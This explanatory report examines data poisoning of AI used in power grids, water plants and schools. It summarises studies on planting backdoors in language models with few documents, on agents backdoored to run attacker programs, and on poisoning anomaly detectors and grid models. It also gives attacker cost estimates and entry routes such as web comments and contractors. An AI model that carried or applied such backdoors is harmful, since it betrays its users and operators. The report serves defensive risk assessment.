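# Securing AI in critical infrastructure and education against tampered training data

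## How training data can be tampered with, and what being secure would mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. The attack exploits the fact that machine learning relies on examples, rather than on rules written by a programmer as in ordinary software. The programmer writes a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure uses the examples to set those numbers. The formula with its numbers filled in is the model.

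Consider a water utility that wants to predict pump failures. Each training record holds some measurements, x (temperature, vibration, pressure), and a label, y, which records whether the pump failed within the following month. The model f turns measurements into a prediction, and training searches for the parameters w that make the total error over all the records as small as possible:

ŵ = the w that minimises Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

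Each training record adds one term to the sum, and a false record counts as much as a true one. Anyone who can add or change records can therefore change the model's parameters. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, is based on this premise. Deleting a false record after training does not remove its effect on the parameters.

### Where data enters

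The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST. It separates predictive AI from generative AI, and utilities and schools use both. A predictive model forecasts or classifies, such as by flagging abnormal sensor readings or estimating which students are likely to drop out. It is usually small, and the organisation or its contractor trains it on local records. A generative model produces text or images. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and tutoring assistants. Hardly any utility or school could train a large language model, so they buy access from a supplier. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, industry tends to run predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business offices.

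A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion fragments for a model with 520 billion parameters. Developers gather that much text by copying web pages, almost none of which they control. An attacker can sometimes buy an expired domain and change the content it serves.

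The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Either the supplier or the buyer may do it. A college, for example, might adapt a purchased model to its own archive of advising emails. Each record has more influence in a small dataset. Parekh (2026) found in *CANARY* that poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning examples could implant harmful behaviour, although it did not appear in the model's output until the share passed 7.5%. Below that level the change was latent, meaning that an auditor could measure it inside the model but a user would not yet see it.

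Attackers can also tamper with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. A dishonest rater can use this process to plant a word that makes the model give forbidden answers whenever a user types it. Ratings from teachers or control-room staff carry the same risk if the supplier trains on them.

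Attackers can use the last entry point, retraining, for as long as the system runs. Organisations retrain their predictive models on recent data because pumps wear, seasons change and new students arrive each year. In all the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, the bad data came in through continuous updating. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software.

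The two kinds of model are therefore vulnerable in nearly opposite ways. To poison a local predictive model, an attacker needs a way into one organisation's records, such as a compromised sensor, an insider or perhaps just a student account, but the organisation holds that data and can inspect it. To poison a bought language model, the attacker may not need any access to the school or utility. The poisoned text may be in pretraining data that the buyer cannot see, and the same flaw affects every other customer of that model.

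### What an attacker can aim for

The NIST taxonomy lists three aims of poisoning. The crudest is to reduce a model's overall accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning because it can make the model useless. For example, an intruder in a school's records system might mark dropouts as graduates. The school's early-warning model, trained on those labels, would then get worse at spotting students at risk. Changing labels in this way is called label flipping, and it may take a large share of false records to do much damage.

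Some models can be damaged with far less tampered data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore used as a research test bed. Each detector learns only from normal operation and flags whatever departs from it. The researchers added records of real attacks to the "normal" training data, equal to 1% of that data, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught (1 is perfect). Three detectors lost more than half their score. One of them, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, fell from 0.876 to about 0.398. A fourth detector, a neural network that had scored best on clean data, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440.

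Other detectors' scores barely changed. The score of a detector that summarises the whole dataset with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, never fell more than 0.045 below its clean score of 0.813, even with ten times as many false records. This is probably because a neighbour-based detector can match later attacks to a single attack record, while a summary of the whole dataset dilutes that record. An operator who chose the detector with the best clean score would have chosen one of the fragile ones. The experiment kept the test data clean, which a plant with a corrupted archive may not be able to do.

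Targeted poisoning is narrower. It makes the model err on a few cases the attacker chooses and work normally otherwise. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who controls a level sensor and wants to report a full tank as nearly empty, so that the pumps keep running and it overflows. The detector is a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings, and it raises an alarm when the gap between reading and reproduction stays above a threshold. The operator retrains it periodically on recent readings that caused no alarm, so the attacker changes the false reading in small steps. Each step stays under the threshold, and the next retraining teaches the detector to treat it as normal, which allows the attacker to go further. Formally, the attacker seeks poisoned samples that minimise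 the retrained detector's reproduction error on the planned attack, on condition that neither those samples nor ordinary readings set off an alarm.

On SWaT data the simpler of their two methods got all seven simulated attacks past a detector that examined two readings at a time, six of them with three poisoned samples or fewer. Longer sequences and a tighter threshold generally raised the cost to the attacker and defeated some attacks. These attackers knew everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of the same type of detector on the same plant's data, found it resistant to all ten attacks tried. The detector's settings may explain the disagreement, given how strongly they mattered to Kravchik and colleagues, but neither result supports a flat verdict on retraining. (Vassilev and colleagues file poisoning of such detectors under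 availability. An attack that hides one planned sabotage and leaves ordinary monitoring intact fits their definition of targeted poisoning better.)

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a university trains a model to grade essays, using several thousand old essays and their marks. Someone with access to the archive inserts an odd phrase into fifty weak essays and raises their marks to the top grade. The trained model may then give top marks to any essay that contains the phrase. The attack success rate would be the share of weak essays with the phrase that receive the top grade. Essays without the phrase receive the same marks as they would have otherwise, so a check on ordinary essays doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to control both the training data and the later input, and a student can control the input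 by including the phrase in an essay.

### Poisoned records with correct labels

A teacher who reread one of the fifty essays would see that its mark is wrong. Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong marks to find. In the university example, some able students could put the same odd phrase into good essays and submit them as usual. Teachers would grade them honestly, so every mark in the archive would be right, but the model could still learn to associate the phrase with high marks.

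*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced attacks on image recognition in which a trusted authority, not the attacker, labels the poisoned examples. The attacker alters a picture slightly, so that it still matches its label to a human eye but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a different picture, the target. A network trained on the altered picture then misclassifies the target. In a test that separated dogs from fish, the attack always succeeded against a model adapted from an existing one. When the whole network was retrained, attacks with fifty poisoned images succeeded up to 60% of the time. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, achieved a success rate above 50% by poisoning 1% of the training images, and they point out that the attack can't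 be detected from overall accuracy.

*HalluProbe* (2026) notes that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker than those with altered labels. They also typically need more poisoned samples. This may be because, when a good essay carries a good mark, its quality already explains the mark, so training has less error left to reduce by relying on the phrase. Still, *SAGE* (2026) points out that the method survives the inspection that would catch a flipped label. It also suits attackers who can contribute data but cannot change the records, which is the position most students are in.

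### Evasion, prompt injection and drift

Several other problems resemble poisoning but need different remedies. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model, not its training data. A familiar example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Evasion may be hard in an industrial plant, because an attacker who controls only some of the sensors has to produce readings that agree with all the others. Kravchik and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for such an attacker to poison the training data instead.

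Prompt injection is specific to language models. They receive instructions and material to work on through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a web page or a student's upload can act as a command. Some chatbots look up documents before they answer, such as a school assistant connected to the staff handbook. Vassilev and colleagues class planting a false page in that handbook as prompt injection, though researchers also use the term "knowledge base poisoning". Unlike poisoned training data, the false page does not change the model's parameters, so taking it out removes the source of the error.

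Data drift is change over time in the data a model receives, without any attacker. A new curriculum or a replacement pump can cause it. The NSA guidance offers the rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This will catch a clumsy intruder but fails against the tank attack, in which the attacker moves slowly so that the detector will treat the false readings as normal. An accident can also do the same damage to the detector as an attack, for example when a badly merged export puts attack records into a "normal" archive.

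### Four tests of security

Securing AI cannot mean proving it safe, because widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has. Vassilev and colleagues observe that people adopt most defences because they appear to work. A more useful standard requires four things of an organisation.

Passwords, access controls and signed files keep outsiders from altering the records. They do little to prevent tampering through people and devices that are authorized to supply data, such as a student who submits an essay or a sensor that an attacker has taken over.

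Whether an organisation can detect poisoned records, either in the data or through the finished model's behaviour, depends on what the attacker wanted. A general loss of accuracy usually shows up in routine performance figures if the test data is clean. Targeted errors and backdoors barely change those figures. Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle, because without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

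Security also means limiting the harm from poisoned data that nobody has found. Developers can train a model so that a few bad records have less influence on it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning that can survive defences applied to the data, and reports that mixing in clean examples can weaken the attack, but only if the defender has enough trusted data. The system around the model matters just as much. For example, a mechanical float switch that stops the pumps at a fixed level will prevent the overflow whatever the detector has learned.

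The remaining test is recovery, which means finding the bad records, returning to a clean model, and keeping the plant or school running in the meantime. Recovery is clearly easier with the local predictive model. The detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested took between 1.5 seconds and about four and a half minutes to train, so for models of that size the hard part is knowing which records to leave out. A school cannot retrain a poisoned language model, so it has to wait for the supplier to fix it or switch to another model. In both cases somebody must first notice the problem, and a well-made backdoor may have no visible effect until the attacker uses it.

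## How much data an attacker must control, and who could do it

Who can attempt poisoning depends on how much data an attacker needs. Researchers used to state that amount as a share of the training data, and a typical pretraining experiment gave the attacker 0.1%. If attackers need that large a share, the largest language models look fairly safe, because they are trained on so much text that few attackers could produce 0.1% of it.

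*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, and found that it fails for backdoors. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### 250 documents at every size

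The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They ran every case three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

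Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, because a reader would then notice the damage.

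With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it gave them no protection. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the sum is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

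The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model normally received. The two shares differ by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked equally well at both.

To check whether gibberish was a special case, Souly and colleagues tested another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training from a saved copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added poisoned examples of the switch. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

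The attack required more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch of data, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive adjustments. When they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples each. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of mixing the data.

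The pattern held in fine-tuning too. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but obey them when a trigger phrase followed. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, which is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the weak dependence on dataset size is more reliable than the exact numbers.

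They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The German backdoor passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters, mattered far more than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

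### Why a percentage misleads a defender

If a supplier promises that no more than 0.1% of its pretraining text is bad, a dataset of 260 billion tokens could still contain 260 million bad ones. That is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or about 620 times as many as their attack needed.

Spot checks are unlikely to find the tampered documents. If documents in that collection average 1,000 tokens, it contains 260 million of them, and an inspector would have to read about 720,000 chosen at random for an even chance of finding at least one of the 250. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls full screening by experts impractical and far too expensive.

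A college could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it fine-tuned a model on 5,000 advising emails and 50 of them, or 1%, looked odd, it might investigate. Once the archive had grown to 100,000 emails, those 50 would be 0.05% and seem negligible, though they may be nearly as dangerous as before.

Clean data probably fails to dilute a backdoor because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the attacker's rule. But when an attacker flips the label on a pump record, the model also trains on correctly labelled records with similar measurements, which teach it the right answer. Label flipping may therefore require tampering with a large share of the data when a backdoor does not.

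The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is only approximately fixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes a model answer "Michael" in German. In one setting, 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, and 100,000 alone produced German answers at most 4% of the time. A run with 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones produced them 92% of the time, so adding clean examples can strengthen the backdoor. But with 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B lost the behaviour when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Some attacks, such as the one in *Phantom Transfer*, depend on the poisoned share of the data.

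Defenders benefit most from knowing how many records any one person or source can contribute to the training data. That is more useful than relying on the percentage of tampered records being low or on having a large stock of clean data, since neither is a dependable safeguard.

### Getting text into the training set

Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker's documents were already in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that step is for an outsider who posts comments on other people's web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4%. When they put test comments into copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed the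 filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section, so the work is less than the total suggests. However, the researchers posted nothing on live sites, so moderators had no chance to delete anything.

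The content of planted text also affects whether it reaches the model. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Such a developer would therefore probably block the gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents, without noticing it. Advertisements don't help an attacker, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include them.

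### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Later training may weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, more pretraining on clean text slowly eroded the German backdoor. Fine-tuning could be much quicker. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, the opposite of what the attacker had taught, and a hundred examples were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30%. For Llama, they used ordinary clean examples instead, and it took about 100,000 to bring the rate near zero.

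That difference matters in practice, although the two tests used different models. A defender must know what the attacker planted to write a hundred corrections for it, and a school that bought its model doesn't know that.

Two experiments from 2026 reached different results on whether later clean training disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning made models comply with harmful requests, and a later round of clean preference training switched it off. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it survived all later training. It made an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The results may differ because clean preference data contains many refusals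 of harmful requests, which directly oppose the first backdoor, while nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data opposed the second.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt ran the harmful command, since an attacker needs only one. When the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the larger model.

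These results suggest that an attacker with serious aims would need more than 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of that collection is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the backdoor triggered by the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. They did not test the stronger trigger at that level, so the number of documents it needs is unknown.

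The other gap is model size. None of these 2026 experiments trained a model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and that is small by current standards. Studies also disagree on whether larger models keep more or less of what an attacker plants. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

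### False claims and general damage

An attacker may not want a trigger. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on language models that learn from medical misinformation. Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone neurosurgeon whose group did the study, points out that such models rely heavily on unverified training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when the researchers made misinformation 0.001% of the training data. The poisoning was cheap and technically simple. In a collection of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times what Souly and colleagues used.

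The poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the public test sets developers use to compare models. Other researchers found the same. Hu and colleagues' models averaged 58.5% when poisoned and 58.3% when clean, and the poisoned Pythia stayed within one percentage point of the original on every benchmark. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot serve as a primary sign of safety. The same applies when a school chooses a tutoring model from benchmark rankings.

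Alber and colleagues had more success with a filter that checked the model's answers against a structured database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A history teacher or a pump operator may have no comparable database.

Making a model worse at everything is harder. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

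Δ ≈ C × ε^a

They prove that if the loss varied smoothly with ε, the exponent a would generally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues explain this by proposing that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, though they present this as a hypothesis for real language models. The damage here depends on the share whatever the exponent, so adding clean data reduces the damage.

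Medical misinformation perhaps falls between a backdoor and general damage. It needs no trigger, but it concerns a narrow subject on which there may be little correct text to outweigh it.

### Who could tamper

The possible attackers differ in the data they can reach and in how much of it they can supply.

| Attacker | Entry point | Likely volume | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Pretraining, through pages that crawlers copy | Many pages, most of which the filters remove | Favourable answers about a product or cause; a trigger to use later |
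| Data contractor | Fine-tuning examples, labels and ratings | Hundreds of records or more | Payment from a criminal or competitor; a way around a model's refusals |
| Insider | Local archives and the retraining of predictive models | Almost any record | Concealment of theft or sabotage; revenge |
| Student | Essays, quiz answers and feedback | A few dozen records, more with accomplices | Better marks; a prank |
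| Activist | Pretraining, through websites and forums | As much as volunteers will post | Less useful models, as a protest |
| State | All of the above, and suppliers' own networks | Large | A hidden fault in a rival's systems, ready for a crisis |

A web publisher can improve the odds of success by changing a page after a dataset's compilers have approved it. Contractors paid to write training examples may be better placed than anyone outside the supplier, because 50 to 90 examples are an ordinary amount of work for them. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate contracting firms, but that researchers have studied this route less than the open web.

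An insider at a utility needs little data to attack a model, even one that isn't a language model. Kravchik and colleagues hid most of their simulated attacks from a water-plant detector with three or fewer poisoned samples. A single student would struggle to add 50 poisoned examples to the essays a university uses to fine-tune a model, but a class could do it in one assignment if the students agreed to include the same phrase.

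The public evidence about states consists of arguments rather than incidents. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) observe that armed forces now base decisions on AI analysis of large amounts of data, citing the US military's use of its Maven Smart System for targeting in the Iran conflict. They argue that corrupting an opponent's data is therefore a possible military strategy, and that it could profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

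Some American military writers discuss using data poisoning themselves. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, holds that the United States may secretly degrade an adversary's AI and must expect the same in return, with flipped labels and clean-label attacks among the likely methods. *Attacking Big Data*, also from the institute, considers whether poisoning China's data would break the international rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and concludes that the answer depends on what the attacker intends to achieve. Whether the data is public or private matters little to whether the act is coercive, which offers civilian organisations little reassurance.

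### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest older cases are Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, all described above. In 2026 poisoning became a form of protest. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that began in January and asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data where only crawlers will follow them. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project states that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and one source told the news site *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some of the activists are also potential insiders.

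A Reddit group called r/poison, also founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories written as personal experience, a kind of text AI companies are thought to value for training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement aims to make future models too unreliable to trust, and warns of a serious risk of collateral damage.

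These groups have tried to poison models, but nobody has shown that they succeeded. They aim to do general damage, which depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues cite one large model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Poisoning even 0.1% of that would take 11 billion tokens, or about 6.5 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Those documents would also have to get past filters, and Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to sift the material out.

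The best-known success that AdNews reports is a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated. A search summary draws on web pages when the user asks a question, so the incident doesn't show that any model had learned the claim in training. The incident fits the judgement in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that when systems look up documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

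None of these cases involved a utility, an industrial operator, a school or a university. That is some evidence that attackers still find other methods easier, such as stealing a password. It is weaker evidence that no poisoning has taken place in these sectors, because a backdoor can go unnoticed, and an operator who noticed an error could easily blame it on drift or a faulty sensor.

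## What a tampered model could do in power, water and industrial control

Researchers have no real cases at utilities to study, so they estimate the damage from simulations and small test plants. The damage depends mostly on how the model's output is used. A false prediction can do harm within seconds if the model operates a valve, but if the prediction goes into a maintenance report, a week may pass before anyone acts on it.

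### Distance from the machinery

The Purdue Model, a standard way of describing an industrial site, arranges equipment in levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and the office network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it to map where AI is already used or could be. The table lists the uses they identify, along with consequences inferred from what the equipment at each level does.

| Level | Use of AI | What a wrong output could cause |
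|---|---|---|
| Field devices (0) | Sensors supply data for training models at other levels | False readings in every model trained on that data |
| Local controllers (1) | Small models that detect faults, balance loads or hold a safe state | A motor or valve moves wrongly before anyone can react |
| Supervision of one process (2) | Models that warn the control room of early equipment trouble | A missed fault or attack, or so many false alarms that staff ignore them |
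| Supervision of the whole site (3) | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators | A machine fails in service, or staff replace good parts |
| Business systems (4–5) | Language models, agents and analysis of exported plant data | Bad plans and purchases, with physical harm only if someone acts on them |

People have more time to step in at each higher level. At a local controller they may have almost none, so the agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on equipment and want a human involved in critical actions. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions. A controller's model is usually trained before it arrives, so false records at the plant cannot poison it, but tampering at the manufacturer could affect every site that bought the device.

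The agencies discuss a maintenance model that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. Poisoning could also cause the more expensive error of leaving a failing generator in service, for example if an attacker relabelled the records of past failures as healthy.

The network level is an imperfect guide to the harm a tampered model could do, though. Load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will use, can run on ordinary office computers, but operators use the forecasts to help decide which power stations will run the next day.

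### A load forecast that runs 6% low

Grid operators forecast electricity demand, or load, so they can schedule power stations in advance, because many stations take hours to start. A common forecasting method is linear regression, which multiplies each input (temperature, hour, weekday, month) by a parameter and adds up the results. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, applied it to hourly data from ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States. They trained a model with 285 input variables on data from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on data from 2015. Its forecasts missed the actual load by about 4% on average when the data was clean. They then simulated attackers who raised or cut a random share of the historical loads.

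Suppose an attacker cuts a random 30% of those loads by 20%. Least-squares training has an exact formula for the parameters, in which X holds the input variables and y the recorded loads:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The parameters are proportional to y, so if every recorded load fell by 6%, every forecast would fall by 6% too. Random cuts have the same effect on average:

expected recorded load = 0.7 × y + 0.3 × 0.8 × y = 0.94 × y

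When the true load is 10,000 MW, tampering lowers an otherwise correct forecast to about 9,400 MW. The 600 MW shortfall is roughly the output of one large generating unit. The attacker's choice of hours makes little difference. With 17,520 hourly records and 285 variables, chance moves a typical forecast by roughly 1.2 percentage points either way, so the shortfall would be between about 480 and 720 MW in most hours.

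Operators keep spare capacity, called operating reserve, that they can use within minutes if a power station fails. In western North America, the reliability rule has long required reserves of at least 3% of load plus 3% of generation, or enough to cover the largest single failure if that is more. For a system that generates and uses 10,000 MW, the percentages add up to 600 MW, the same size as the forecast error.

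That alone would not black out the grid, because operators watch the actual load, update their forecasts during the day, and can start fast generators or buy power from neighbours. The danger is that a power station fails on an evening when the reserve is already making up for the bad forecast. Raising the historical loads instead would mainly waste money, because too many stations would be running. Song and Wang likewise link false cuts to brownouts and false increases to economic losses.

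This attack would also be easy to notice. Electricity demand rises and falls smoothly, so an hour recorded 20% below the hours on either side of it stands out on a chart, and the archive would contain about 5,256 such hours. The poisoned model's forecasts would also be too low most of the time, whereas a clean model errs in both directions. An operator who compared the forecasts with metered load would probably see the pattern within days. But if the operator tested the model only on the tampered archive, the forecasts would look unbiased, because the test data would be 6% too low as well.

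A more careful attacker might lower the recorded loads only for cold winter evenings, for several hours in a row. That would alter far fewer records and barely change the annual average, but it would lower the forecast when the grid has the least spare capacity. Some of the error would spread to other hours, because the regression shares parameters between them.

Attackers have already shown interest in load forecasting. Song and Wang mention a 2018 cyberattack on a major US forecast provider, although they do not describe it as poisoning.

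### Models that set generator output

Once the power stations are running, the operator has to decide how much each should produce. Engineers call this the optimal power flow problem. If Pᵢ is the output of generator i and Cᵢ the cost of producing it, the operator wants to

minimise Σ Cᵢ(Pᵢ)

while supply matches demand at every point of the grid, every generator stays within its range and no line carries more than its capacity. Operators often solve the problem every 15 minutes with conventional software, which is reliable but slow. A neural network trained on that software's past answers can produce a new one almost at once.

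In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned three such networks. The training data consisted of 200 samples from a standard test grid with 200 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The attacker knew the data and had a rough idea of the network's structure. The attack changed the demand figures by up to 75%, in whichever direction increased the model's error.

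The three designs treat physical limits differently. The penalty method increases the training loss whenever an answer breaks a limit, which discourages violations without preventing them. DC3 calculates part of the answer from the supply-and-demand equations, then moves the whole answer towards the permitted range in a fixed number of steps. LOOP-LC converts the network's output into an answer that satisfies all the limits.

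| Design | Cost gap, clean | Cost gap, poisoned | Average violation, clean | Average violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap is the difference between the cost of the model's schedule and the lowest possible cost, as a share of the lowest. If the cheapest safe schedule cost $100,000 and the whole gap were extra cost, LOOP-LC's schedule would cost about $103,800 when the model is clean and $111,000 when it is poisoned. The violation is the distance from the model's answer to the nearest permitted one. Agah and colleagues give no unit for it, so it is useful for comparing designs but not for identifying which line would overload.

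DC3 came closest to the lowest cost on clean data but was furthest from it after poisoning. A good score on clean data did not indicate robustness, which was also true of the water-plant detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested. LOOP-LC kept within the limits because a programmer wrote them into its calculations, where training data cannot change them. The guarantee covers only the limits that the programmer included. The study's simplified model of power flow leaves out voltage, which a real grid must also keep within limits.

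Changes of 75% would probably be noticed. Agah and colleagues reasoned that operators would spot values that had doubled or dropped to zero, but that 75% changes were hard to detect in their data because most of the scaled values were very small. However, a small scaled value can represent the demand of a whole town. If that demand was 100 MW, the tampered record would show 25 MW or 175 MW, and any comparison with metered totals would expose the change.

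An even simpler check is to subtract total demand from total generation in each training record. The result must be zero because the simplified model ignores losses in the lines. If an attacker raises the demand figures but not the generation figures, the difference reveals the tampering. The attacker could solve each altered case again so that the totals match, but the record would then be a correct answer for an unusual day and would probably do much less harm.

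The experiment is therefore better evidence about the three designs than about how much damage a hidden attack would cause. Smaller changes may still matter, since the penalty method and DC3 broke the limits at every size of perturbation shown in the charts.

An operator can also check whether the finished model's schedules respect the limits, which is much easier than finding the cheapest schedule. This check would catch the impossible schedules from the penalty method and DC3, but not the extra cost of poisoned LOOP-LC, whose schedules are all physically possible. To find that extra cost, the operator would have to solve some of the same cases with the conventional software and compare the results.

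### When a small forecasting error does more damage

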